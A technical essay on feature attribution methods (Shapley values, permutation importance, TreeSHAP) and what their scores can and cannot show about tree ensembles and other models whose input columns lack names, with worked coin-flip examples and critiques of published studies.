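# Feature attribution without feature names: what Shapley values and permutation importance can say about opaque models

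## What attribution scores measure, and what missing names take away

Feature attribution methods score how much each input of a predictive model contributes to the model's output or accuracy. Two widely used methods are Shapley values, which come from game theory, and permutation importance, which comes from work on decision trees. Analysts use them when a model performs too many internal operations for anyone to follow directly.

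The scores normally appear next to names such as age, income or blood pressure. Some models have inputs without names, for example because a data owner stripped the headings from a table before sharing it, or because the inputs are internal quantities that a neural network formed during training. The scores are calculated the same way without names, but it is much less clear which conclusions still follow from them.

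### Models as functions of columns

In a tabular dataset, each row is one case and each column is one input variable. A model trained on that table is a function $f$ that turns the $d$ column values of a row, $x=(x_1,\dots,x_d)$, into a number, such as a price or the probability that a borrower defaults. An attribution gives each column a score, either for its share in one prediction (a local attribution) or for its part in the model's behaviour over many rows (a global attribution).

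A decision tree computes its output through a series of comparisons. The first compares one column with a threshold, for instance column 2 with 130, and the result sends the row left or right. More comparisons follow until the row reaches a leaf, an end point that holds the output. If the tree is small, a person can trace these steps by hand.

Tree ensembles add or average many such trees. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) introduced the random forest, which grows each tree on a random resample of the rows and considers only a small random group of columns at each comparison. The trees then vote, or the forest averages their outputs if the outcome is a number. Gradient boosting, the other common method, adds trees one at a time and fits each new one to the remaining errors of the earlier ones. Both methods tend to predict well, but their models can't be read with pencil and paper as a single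 tree can. Breiman used 1,000 trees when measuring which columns mattered.

### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley devised the Shapley value in the early 1950s to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's fair share is the difference in profit with and without that person, averaged with suitable weights over every possible group of colleagues.

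For a model, the columns are the players. Let $D$ be the set of all $d$ columns, and let $v(S)$ be the value of the game when only the columns in the set $S$ are known. The Shapley value of column $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the change in value when column $i$ joins the columns already in $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the columns in $S$ come before column $i$. With three columns, this fraction is 1/3 when column $i$ comes first, 1/6 for each of the two cases where one other column comes before it, and 1/3 when it comes last. So the Shapley value is a column's average marginal contribution over all possible orders of the columns. The number of sets doubles with each extra column and passes a million at twenty, so most software approximates the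 sum or exploits the model's structure, as TreeSHAP does for tree ensembles.

Four properties, or axioms, single out this formula:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the whole amount at stake, $v(D)-v(\emptyset)$.
- Symmetry: two columns that make the same difference to every set of other columns get the same score.
- Null player: a column that never changes the value gets zero.
- Linearity: if one game is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

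Linearity is convenient for ensembles because a feature's Shapley value in a sum of trees is the sum of its Shapley values in the individual trees.

The axioms apply to the game $v$, though, and a model does not come with one. An analyst has to decide what counts as the model's output when only some columns are known. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) surveyed the ways practitioners do this and found that they give very different results. In their view, this makes the uniqueness theorem meaningless for model explanation. That seems right, at least in that the theorem specifies how to divide $v$ but not how to choose it.

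### Two ways to leave a column out

The rule for $v(S)$ is called the value function, and two versions dominate. For a row $x$, write $x_S$ for the values of the known columns and $X_{\bar S}$ for random values of the rest. The marginal value function is

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

and the conditional value function is

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

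To compute the marginal version, an analyst takes a set of example rows (the background data), overwrites the known columns with the values from the row under study, runs the model on each row and averages the outputs. The conditional version draws the missing values only from cases that match the row on the known columns. Exact matches are scarce in real data, so analysts usually must fit another model to estimate the conditional distribution. Either way, $v(D)$ is the prediction and $v(\emptyset)$ is the average prediction, so the scores divide the gap between the two. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two value functions agree only when the columns are independent.

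*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a small example of how far apart they can be. The model takes two columns and returns the first: $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$. In the data, the first column is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the second is always a copy of it. For a row where both equal 1, the values are as follows.

| Known columns | Marginal value | Conditional value |
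|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| column 1 | 1 | 1 |
| column 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

With the marginal values, column 1 adds 1/2 whether it comes first or second, and column 2 never adds anything, so the scores are 1/2 and 0. With the conditional values, whichever column comes first adds 1/2 and the other adds nothing, so each scores 1/4, and column 2 gets half the credit even though the function ignores it.

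Janzing and colleagues regard this as a flaw. The same thing happens with real data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes a linear model that predicts five-year mortality for 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, but conditional Shapley values still gave it credit when it was included among the columns to score, because it correlates with the columns the model does use. The marginal version has a different defect. It mixes one row's values with another's, so it can evaluate the model on combinations that never occur.

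For a linear model with coefficients $\beta_i$, the marginal Shapley value reduces to $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, where $\mu_i$ is the column's average. A column therefore gets zero in any row where it equals its average, even if the model relies on it heavily in other rows. The sign depends on both the coefficient and whether the row's value is above or below the average.

### Permutation importance

Breiman took a different route. A forest leaves out about a third of the rows when growing each tree, so those rows can serve as a test set for that tree. Breiman shuffled the values of one column among the left-out rows, ran the rows down the trees again, and compared the resulting votes with the true classes. The score was the percentage increase in the misclassification rate. In the general form now in use, with $n$ rows, known outcomes $y_k$, a loss $L$ that measures error and a random reordering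 $\pi$ of the rows,

$$\text{PI}_j=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}L\bigl(y_k,f(x_k^{\pi,j})\bigr)-\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}L\bigl(y_k,f(x_k)\bigr),$$

where $x_k^{\pi,j}$ is row $k$ with its value in column $j$ swapped for the value from row $\pi(k)$.

The outcome $y$ appears in this formula but not in the usual Shapley calculation, which needs only a model, a row and background data. The two scores can therefore disagree. Suppose the true outcome equals column 1, but a badly fitted model returns column 1 plus column 2, and the two columns are independent with average zero. The marginal Shapley value of column 2 is $x_2$, which is often large, because the model uses that column. Its permutation importance under squared error is zero, because column 2 only adds error to the predictions and shuffling it leaves the average squared error unchanged.

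Shapley's formula can also divide up accuracy if someone supplies the outcomes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) do this in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* with a method called SAGE, in which $v(S)$ is the predictive performance that the columns in $S$ make possible. Correlation causes problems here too. According to *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025), SAGE can credit columns that the model never uses and tends to give most columns some credit.

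Breiman's own diabetes example shows that permutation importance also needs careful interpretation. The data have 768 patients and eight columns, which the paper identifies only by number. Variable 2 had by far the highest importance, followed by 8 and then 6. A forest trained on variable 2 alone had an error of 29.7%, against 23.1% for all eight columns. Adding variable 8 to variable 2 reduced the error only to 29.4%, while adding variable 6 instead reduced it to 26.4%. Breiman explained that variable 8 carries some of the same information as variable 2. A forest trained on both relies on both, so shuffling either one raises its error, even though adding one to a forest that already has the other may help little.

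### Three questions behind one score

People who ask whether a column is important may want to know whether the function uses it, whether it holds information about the outcome, or whether it causes the outcome. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) separate these questions in *Null importance* by asking what it would take for a column not to matter.

A column does not matter to the function if changing it never changes the output. This is a property of $f$ alone. A column does not matter as information if it adds no information about the outcome once the other columns are known. Raskutti and colleagues treat loss of predictive accuracy separately because it also depends on which kinds of model are allowed, but the information and accuracy criteria coincide with a flexible enough class of models and a suitable loss function. A column does not matter as a cause if setting it to a different value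 in the world would not change the outcome.

Even in simple cases, whether a model uses a feature, whether the feature adds predictive information, and whether it causes the outcome can have different answers. If two columns are identical and the model averages them, the model uses both, yet neither adds information to the other. If a treatment works only by changing a blood marker that determines the outcome, the treatment is a cause, yet it adds nothing for a forecaster who already has the marker. If an outcome records whether two independent fair coin flips differ, neither flip alone helps predict it, but the two together predict it perfectly.

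For the first question, a nonzero marginal Shapley value or permutation importance means that the function depends on the column somewhere, because both scores are exactly zero when the function ignores a column. A zero score doesn't mean that the function ignores the column, as the column at its average and the badly fitted model above both show. Even a nonzero score doesn't establish dependence for conditional Shapley values, which can be nonzero for a column that the function ignores but that copies one it uses.

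The conditional version comes closer to answering a question about information. In the 2020 paper, Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between the two versions should depend on the purpose, and they tested this on two tasks. In the first, a loan applicant wants to know what to change to get a better decision from a particular model. Setting the top-ranked columns to their averages lowered the predicted risk of default much faster when the ranking came from marginal Shapley values. In the second, they simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes and tried to recover the 40. The conditional ranking found more of the true genes because it spread credit to correlated genes that the fitted model had happened to drop. I would not take the gene result as a reason to look for causes this way in general, since the simulated response was a plain sum of the causal genes.

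Neither score measures causal effects in the world. Chen and colleagues point out in their 2022 survey that the marginal version intervenes only on the model's inputs, not on the things those inputs describe. Statistical association and causation coincide when someone has assigned the column's values at random, as in a clinical trial, but an analyst has to know where the column came from to know whether that happened.

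Readers often treat an answer to the first question as an answer to the others. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 700 business-research papers that cited SHAP, the best-known Shapley method, or LIME, which fits a simple model around a single prediction. Of the 150 that used either method to explain a model, 42% drew conclusions about the data, typically that some column has a positive effect on the outcome or matters more than another. In simulations with a known linear relationship, the explanations often got even the direction of the effect wrong. One reason is that, in the linear formula above, a column that raises the outcome gets a negative score in every row where its value is below average. The survey covers one discipline, so the 42% may not apply to others, but these researchers knew their subject and had column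 names to work with.

### Columns without meaning

In the mildest case, only the feature's name is hidden and its values are unchanged, as with "variable 2" in Breiman's diabetes example.

An owner may also recode the values by rescaling them, sorting them into bins or swapping the codes for categories. Chen and colleagues give a linear model that includes gender, coded 0 or 1, and use a row of zeros as the only background example. A man's gender gets a score of 0 when male is coded as 0, but −10 in an equivalent model where male is coded as 1. Anyone who sees the heading "gender" can tell that the zero is arbitrary, but without the heading it looks like a natural starting point. Using the column's average as the reference removes the discrepancy in this example.

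Other columns are mixtures of the original variables. Breiman built such mixtures to improve accuracy. He added up three randomly chosen inputs, each multiplied by a random weight between −1 and 1, and let the trees split on the sum. There is no ordinary word for such a sum, even for someone who knows the names of all the original variables.

Features that a neural network learns in training pose a further problem, because no one has a list of their names that could be revealed later. Before researchers can score these features, they have to decide what counts as one feature. They can do this, for instance, with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first network's internal activity as a sum of a few active parts.

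### What the names were doing

Neither formula uses column names. The Shapley value depends on the columns only through $v$. Shapley's original symmetry axiom, as stated in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, requires that renumbering the players renumber the scores and change nothing else. Permutation importance depends on the values, the outcomes and the model. If an owner deletes the headings but leaves the trained model and the data alone, every score stays the same, given the same random shuffles, and the claim that a function depends on column 2 is as well supported as before. Recoding or mixing the columns can change the scores, because it changes the columns themselves.

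Without a feature's name, readers can't apply what they already know about the feature. This is easy to check with Breiman's examples because the column headings are public. The *Pima Indians Diabetes Database* (1990) of the National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases lists variable 2 as blood glucose two hours into a glucose tolerance test, variable 6 as body mass index and variable 8 as age. Under its definition of the outcome, a patient has diabetes if two-hour glucose reached 200 mg/dl at any survey examination, or if routine care found the disease. The top-ranked column, variable 2, therefore measures the same quantity that defines the outcome. That may be legitimate if the reading came well before the diagnosis, or it may be a leak, meaning that the inputs contain the outcome they are supposed to predict. A reader who sees "variable 2" instead of "glucose" has no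 reason to ask about the dates.

The first column in the same file is the number of pregnancies. Shuffling it can give a 21-year-old the count from a 50-year-old woman, and the model then has to extrapolate because the combination is unlike anything in its training data. The mismatch is obvious from the column headings, but an analyst without them could easily miss it because each of the row's eight values is within its usual range.

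In Breiman's second example, a forest predicts the party of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling variable 4 tripled the error, and a forest that used only variable 4 had an error of 4.3%, about the same as one that used all 16 votes. In the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Congressional Voting Records*, the fourth vote is on freezing physicians' fees. Party more plausibly influenced the vote, and nobody who knew what the vote was about would conclude that it made members Republicans or Democrats. Without the column headings, "variable 4 drives the outcome" would sound like a reasonable summary of the result.

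An analyst can recover some of this information from the values alone. Correlations reveal columns that may be duplicates, but they cannot distinguish one quantity measured twice from two quantities that move together. Plots show which pairs of values never occur in the data, but not whether those pairs are impossible or merely rare. Leaks and causes are harder to identify, because a leaked outcome and a legitimate strong predictor can produce identical scores, and so can a cause and a consequence. To tell them apart, the analyst needs to know who measured the column, when, and whether anyone set its values on purpose.

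## Two tree ensembles that make the same predictions from different columns

Two models can make identical predictions and still get different attribution scores, as a table with three columns shows. Columns 1 and 3 hold independent fair coin flips, written as 0 or 1, and column 2 is a copy of column 1. The four possible rows, (0,0,0), (0,0,1), (1,1,0) and (1,1,1), are therefore equally likely. The outcome is $y=2X_1+X_3$, which gives 0, 1, 2 and 3 for these rows.

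Two models predict this outcome perfectly:

$$f_A(x)=2x_1+x_3,\qquad f_B(x)=x_1+x_2+x_3.$$

Both models are sums of trees with one split each. Model A has one tree that returns 2 when column 1 equals 1, and another that returns 1 when column 3 equals 1. Model B has three trees, one per column, and each returns 1 when its column equals 1. All the trees return 0 otherwise. The models differ only on rows where columns 1 and 2 have different values. At (1,0,0), for example, A returns 2 and B returns 1. Such rows never occur, so no held-out test can distinguish the models.

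Ordinary training can produce ensembles similar to A or B. A boosting algorithm that examines every column finds equally good splits in columns 1 and 2 and has to break the tie, often by column position. If it breaks the tie the same way in every tree, the result resembles A. A random forest doesn't always have both copies to choose from at a split, so it uses column 1 at some splits and column 2 at others, which is closer to B.

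### Shapley values for the two models

The table gives the value function for the row (1,1,1), where both models return 3.

| Known columns | A, marginal | B, marginal | A or B, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| all | 3 | 3 | 3 |

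On the line where only column 2 is known, the marginal rule fills columns 1 and 3 from background rows, so A returns 1.5 on average, the same as when nothing is known. Under the conditional rule, a 1 in column 2 means that column 1 is also 1, so the average rises to 2.5.

Under the marginal rule, column 1 of model A adds 1 to every set of other columns, column 2 adds nothing and column 3 adds 0.5, so the Shapley values are (1, 0, 0.5). In model B every column always adds 0.5, so the values are (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Under the conditional rule, whichever of the two copies, columns 1 and 2, comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing. Averaged over all orderings, each copy gets 0.5, so both models get (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Each set of values adds up to 1.5, the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.

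The conditional scores match because the conditional rule runs a model only on rows that occur, and A and B are the same on those rows. The marginal scores differ because the marginal rule also runs the models on rows that never occur, such as (1,0,1). The marginal rule describes each function correctly, but the data do very little to determine which function an analyst gets. For any number $c$, the model $c\,x_1+(2-c)\,x_2+x_3$ predicts perfectly and has marginal Shapley values $(c/2,\ 1-c/2,\ 1/2)$. With $c=5$, column 1 gets 2.5 and column 2 gets −1.5, even though the two columns are identical. The data don't rule out that model, although a tree-growing algorithm is unlikely to produce it.

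### Scores based on error

Permutation importance differs between the models even more than Shapley values do. Shuffling column 1, a coin flip, changes its value about half the time. When the value changes, model A's prediction is off by 2, a squared error of 4, so its average squared error rises by 2. Model B's prediction is off by only 1, so its average squared error rises by 0.5. Splitting a model's reliance equally between two copies of a column halves each copy's Shapley value but divides its permutation importance by four.

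Two variants measure what a column adds beyond the others. Conditional permutation importance shuffles a column only among rows that match on the remaining columns. Drop-and-refit importance retrains the model without the column.

| Rise in squared error | A: columns 1, 2, 3 | B: columns 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary permutation | 2, 0, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Conditional permutation | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 |
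| Drop and refit | 0, 0, 0.25 | 0, 0, 0.25 |
| Columns 1 and 2 shuffled together | 2 for the pair | 2 for the pair |

Column 1 never varies among rows with the same value in column 2, so shuffling it within those rows changes nothing. Dropping column 1 doesn't increase the error either, because the refitted model can use column 2. Column 3 scores 0.25 under drop-and-refit and 0.5 under shuffling because the refitted model uses a constant 0.5 in its place, which gives a lower average squared error than a random 0 or 1.

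The zeros are correct for each copy considered separately, but they are a poor guide to which columns to delete. An analyst who removed every column with a score of zero would lose both copies. The best remaining model would be $1+x_3$, and the squared error would rise from 0 to 1.

Shuffling the two copies, columns 1 and 2, together removes the difference between A and B. If each row receives both values from the same other row, the columns still match, and both models are tested only on the kinds of row that occur in the data. Shuffling both columns separately raises the error by 2 for A but only 1.5 for B.

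The same approach works for Shapley values. An analyst can treat the pair as one player that is either known or unknown. In any model that fits these data perfectly, the pair then scores 1 and column 3 scores 0.5. Adding the copies' separate marginal scores also gives 1 for A and B, but that isn't reliable in general. Suppose model A had an extra term that returned $x_3$ whenever columns 1 and 2 disagreed. Its predictions on real rows would not change, but column 3's marginal score at (1,1,1) would rise from 0.5 to about 0.58 and the pair's total would fall to about 0.92.

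*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related axiom: as two columns become redundant, their explanation should approach that of a single merged column. Its example is a temperature recorded in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. Exact copies are easy to find without names because their values match in every row. Correlated columns that aren't identical are harder because there is no obvious cutoff for grouping them.

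### How TreeSHAP computes the scores

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced TreeSHAP, which computes exact Shapley values for tree ensembles without evaluating every subset of columns.

The existing method for single predictions, due to Saabas, followed a row down each tree and credited every change in the expected output to the column tested at that point. Because it considers only one order of the columns, a column's score can fall when its effect grows. In an example from the 2018 paper, a tree returns a disease risk of 80 for someone with both fever and cough and about 0 otherwise. It tests fever first, so the expected output goes from 20 to 40 to 80, and cough gets 40 of the 60 points. A second tree adds 10 points of risk whenever cough is present and tests cough first. The expected output now goes from 25 to 50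 to 90, and cough gets only 25 points, although its effect is larger than in the first tree. Averaging over both orders gives cough 30 points in the first tree and 35 in the second.

To average over all orders, TreeSHAP needs a value function. The path-dependent version computes it by working down from the top of the tree. At each split, it follows the row's branch if the tested column is treated as known. Otherwise, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighted by the share of training rows that went each way. Tree software normally stores the row counts with the model, so this version needs no background data.

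Repeating this walk for every set takes time proportional to $TL2^d$ for $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves each and $d$ columns. The fast algorithm uses the fact that a leaf's contribution depends only on the columns tested on the way to it. Write $P$ for those columns and $w_\ell$ for the leaf's output. For each column $j$ in $P$, let $o_j$ be 1 if the row passes every test on that column along the path, and 0 if it fails one. Let $z_j$ be the product of the shares of training rows that went the right way at those tests. The leaf then adds

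$$w_\ell\prod_{j\in P\cap S}o_j\prod_{j\in P\setminus S}z_j$$

to $v(S)$, and substituting this into Shapley's formula gives

$$\phi_i=\sum_{\ell:\,i\in P}w_\ell\,(o_i-z_i)\sum_{S\subseteq P\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|P|-|S|-1)!}{|P|!}\prod_{j\in S}o_j\prod_{j\in P\setminus(S\cup\{i\})}z_j.$$

The inner sum still runs over sets, but each product's weight depends only on the size of the set, so TreeSHAP keeps one running total per size. When it passes a test on a new column, it updates the totals to include sets with and without that column. If the path tests the same column again, TreeSHAP undoes the earlier update and combines the two tests. At a leaf, it removes one column at a time to get that column's inner sum.

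For trees of maximum depth $h$, the total time is proportional to $TLh^2$. In 2018, explaining one prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10 over 100 columns took 0.08 seconds. The *Linear TreeShap* algorithm (2022) reduced the factor $h^2$ to $h$.

The formula also shows that the scores are linear in the leaf outputs. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use this in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* to calculate how far the scores could move if a few extra training rows of unknown class landed in the leaves. For some cases, the scores are very fragile even though every split stays the same.

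#### The path-dependent version is neither marginal nor conditional

The 2018 paper describes the walk down the tree as an estimate of the conditional expectation, but model A shows that the estimate can be poor. Column 2 appears in none of A's trees, so no leaf contributes to its score, and the path-dependent version gives (1, 0, 0.5) instead of the true conditional values, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). When column 2 is known and column 1 is not, the algorithm averages both branches equally at the split on column 1, although column 2 determines which branch is right. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) traces the error to an implicit assumption that the columns used for splitting are independent of the others.

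The result for model A happens to equal the marginal one, but the two can differ. Consider a tree on the same data that returns 2 if columns 1 and 2 are both 1, and 0 otherwise. It can test the columns in either order without changing the function. If it tests column 1 first, half the training rows pass, and all of those also pass the second test, so $z_1=1/2$ and $z_2=1$. For a row where both columns are 1, the path-dependent scores are then $2(1-1/2)=1$ for column 1 and $2(1-1)=0$ for column 2. If the tree tests column 2 first, the scores are 0 and 1. The marginal scores are 0.5 for each column in both trees.

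A real algorithm wouldn't add a test that separates no training rows, but nearly the same thing happens if the copy has a few errors. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) constructs two trees that compute the same function and that a training algorithm would score almost equally, yet TreeSHAP ranks their columns differently. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives another pair of equivalent trees, in which one column's path-dependent scores have opposite signs. These scores depend on how the trees are arranged as well as on the function they compute.

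#### The marginal version

Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, added a version that computes marginal Shapley values. It compares the row under study with one background row at a time. If both rows take the same branch at a test, the algorithm follows that branch. If they take different branches, it explores both and records that the column's value must come from the row under study in one and from the background row in the other.

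Suppose the path to a leaf needs $a$ columns from the row and $b$ from the background. The leaf counts only when all $a$ columns are known and none of the $b$ columns is. Each of the $a$ columns gains $w_\ell\,(a-1)!\,b!/(a+b)!$, and each of the $b$ columns loses $w_\ell\,a!\,(b-1)!/(a+b)!$. Averaging over the background rows gives the final scores. In the tree that needs both copies to equal 1, comparing the row (1,1) with the background row (0,0) gives each column 1, and comparing it with the background row (1,1) gives each column 0. Each column's average is 0.5, whichever column the tree tests first.

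With $R$ background rows, Lundberg and colleagues give the running time as $TRL$. The documentation for Seldon's *TreeSHAP* package gives it as $TRLh$ and warns users who supply more than 1,000 background rows. In that package, users who supply no background data get the path-dependent version and users who supply some get the marginal version, so they can choose a value function without noticing. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) also fails to distinguish between value functions, treating the path-dependent version as another name for the conditional one.

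### The dispute over value functions

Both sides of this dispute can object to Model A's scores, because the conditional method gives a score to a column the model ignores and the marginal scores depend on rows that never occur.

Janzing and colleagues begin their argument for marginal values by separating a real-world quantity from the number fed to the model. Working more hours may change a person's income, but editing the "hours worked" column changes only the model's output. In this narrow sense the inputs cause the output, and if someone sets one input by hand, the remaining inputs keep their usual joint distribution. Averaging the model's output over that distribution gives exactly the marginal value function. This doesn't require knowing how the real quantities affect each other, so the argument works just as well for unlabelled columns.

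Their numerical evidence is weaker than their argument. They used linear models, including 1,000 fitted to randomly chosen columns of smartphone motion data, and measured how far marginal and conditional Shapley values were from the "true" contribution, which they took to be the coefficient times the value's distance from the column's average. The marginal values were much closer. But that product is the marginal Shapley value of a linear model, so anyone who prefers conditional values would reject it as the true contribution.

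The case for conditional values is that a model's behaviour on impossible rows is an accident of training. Replacing model A with model B would leave every prediction the same, so it seems strange for the explanations to change. Chen and colleagues add that conditional values can show when a model relies on a sensitive column indirectly, through other columns that correlate with it, although they note that a plain correlation analysis can also find those columns.

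Conditional scores depend awkwardly on which columns the analyst lists. If the list for model A contains only columns 1 and 3, column 1 scores 1. Adding column 2 to the list lowers column 1's score to 0.5, though the model is the same. Chen and colleagues saw the same effect in their mortality model, where listing body mass index, which the model did not use, lowered the relative importance of the other columns. Someone working from a stripped table usually can't tell which columns the owner removed before sharing it.

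Chen and colleagues, who choose between marginal and conditional Shapley values according to the purpose, also found that changing the model can sometimes remove the need for conditional values. In their gene experiment, they replaced the original model, a lasso, with an elastic net, which also penalises the squares of the coefficients. The elastic net's marginal values identified the true genes about as well as the lasso's conditional values. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the conditional distributions took six hours.

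The coin example shows why this works. The absolute sizes of the coefficients on the copies sum to 2 in both A and B, so a lasso penalises them equally. Their squares sum to 4 in A and 2 in B, so a penalty on squares is smaller for B. Training with the squared penalty therefore shares the credit between the copies, and an analyst can then use marginal values and still see both.

A third position brings in causes outside the model. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) still sets an input by hand but lets the change spread to other columns as it would in the world. If column 1 causes column 2, model B's scores at (1,1,1) are (0.75, 0.25, 0.5). If column 2 causes column 1, the first two scores swap. The data look identical either way, so the method requires knowledge of the causal direction, which is lost when the column names are removed.

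*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between the marginal and conditional versions a source of controversy, and it places several earlier papers on the opposite side from where Chen and colleagues put them. It is sensible to choose according to purpose, but for unlabelled columns the marginal version is a better default, because anyone who has the model can check a marginal score by editing the inputs and running the model again. A conditional score also depends on an estimate of how the columns vary together.

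### Importance across all the good models

Real models are rarely perfect, and many can be about equally accurate. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect after Kurosawa's film, in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) conclude that accuracy alone therefore can't justify choosing one model over another. For the same reason, it can't justify choosing one model's list of important columns over another's.

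One response is to report a range. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, start from a version of permutation importance that they call model reliance:

$$\text{MR}(f)=\frac{\text{expected loss of } f \text{ with the column scrambled}}{\text{expected loss of } f}.$$

A reliance of 1 means that scrambling does not change the loss, and a reliance of 2 means that scrambling doubles it. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance among all models in a chosen class whose loss is within a chosen margin of a reference model's.

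The ratio is undefined for models A and B because their loss is zero, but adding noise to the outcome makes it defined. Suppose the outcome is $2X_1+X_3$ plus independent noise with variance 1. Every model of the form $c\,x_1+(2-c)\,x_2+x_3$ then has the smallest possible expected squared error, 1, and its reliance on column 1 is $1+c^2/2$. If $c$ can be anything from 0 to 2, the model class reliance for each of columns 1 and 2 runs from 1 to 3, so a good model may ignore either copy or depend on it completely. When the two copies are scrambled together, the reliance is 3 in every one of these models. Because this value doesn't vary, it supports a conclusion about the prediction problem itself, that no accurate model of this form can do without the pair.

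But the range depends on the class of models. With no limit on $c$, the upper end for a single copy would be infinite. The range is also hard to compute for complicated models, and Fisher and colleagues left neural networks as an open problem.

They applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Since they could not inspect COMPAS, they looked for flexible models that predicted its scores well from public records in Broward County, Florida, and measured how much such models could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and possible stand-ins for them were probably not the dominant factors in the scores. To reach this conclusion, they had to assume that at least one of their accurate models relies on those columns as much as COMPAS does, and they had to know which columns record race and sex.

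### How often accurate models disagree

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured the disagreement on 24 public datasets with between 4 and 856 columns. The study trained four kinds of tree ensemble (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and random forest) and a logistic regression on each dataset, with three random seeds. For each model, it ranked the columns by Shapley value on every test row where all five models predicted the same class, about 68% of rows on average. It compared the models' rankings in pairs using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

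Of 93,510 comparisons, 35.4% had a correlation below 0.5 and 18.0% had one below 0.3. Pairs of tree ensembles had an average correlation of 0.676, compared with 0.415 for a tree ensemble paired with the logistic regression. In an analysis of 20 of the datasets, 76.8% of pairs differed on at least one of the three highest-ranked columns.

Even among the tree ensembles, the three boosting methods agreed more closely with each other (0.71 to 0.73) than with the random forest (0.59 to 0.61). Thackshanaramana attributes this to the random forest's more diffuse scores. We would expect this if boosting tends to split on one of several similar columns while a forest spreads its splits among them, as in models A and B.

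These numbers are good evidence that rankings vary between accurate models, but weaker evidence of why. The models differed in accuracy, with the logistic regression averaging 79.2% and the tree ensembles 81.8% to 82.7%. Two models can also agree on a class when one gives it a probability of 0.51 and the other 0.99. Finally, the scores came from TreeSHAP for the trees and from KernelSHAP, a sampling method, for the logistic regression. KernelSHAP uses the marginal value function in practice, so if TreeSHAP ran in its path-dependent form, part of the difference in rankings comes from the value function and not from the models.

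A smaller experiment was meant to rule out chance differences in training. On identical splits of 20 datasets, XGBoost and logistic regression had an average correlation of 0.369, whereas two XGBoost models with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1. The second figure probably shows very little, because XGBoost does no random sampling with its default settings, so a new seed on the same data should produce the same model.

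Thackshanaramana explains the gap between trees and linear models by interactions, cases where the effect of one column depends on another, which trees can represent and linear models can't. Interactions are plausibly part of the cause, but the accompanying theorem assumes that tree models with the same predictions end up with the same Shapley values as data accumulate. Models A and B are a counterexample under the marginal rule. They agree on every row that can occur, so more data would never separate them. Neither contains an interaction, so duplicated information is enough to make their Shapley values differ.

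The study found that trees and linear models agreed less on datasets with more columns, and the average correlation was only 0.287 above 50 columns. Wider tables have more possible interactions, but they also tend to have more overlapping columns, so the trend fits both explanations.

In one of its examples, XGBoost and logistic regression predicted the same income class for each of 200 people in a census dataset. The highest-ranked features were mostly marital status, relationship and occupation for XGBoost, and years of education, sex and age for logistic regression. These lists share no columns, but "relationship" includes the values "husband" and "wife", which reveal marital status and sex, so a reader who sees the column names can tell that the two models may be using much of the same information. Without the names, the analyst would have to find that overlap in the values.

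Comparing several models doesn't require feature names. Thackshanaramana suggests doing it routinely, by averaging the rank correlations between all pairs of models for the prediction in question. When four models averaged above 0.7, their explanation agreed with that of a fifth 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when they averaged below 0.5. The thresholds came from the same data as these percentages, so they may work less well elsewhere. High agreement also doesn't show that the shared ranking is the only good one. For example, several boosting algorithms that break ties by column position would all choose column 1 over its copy.

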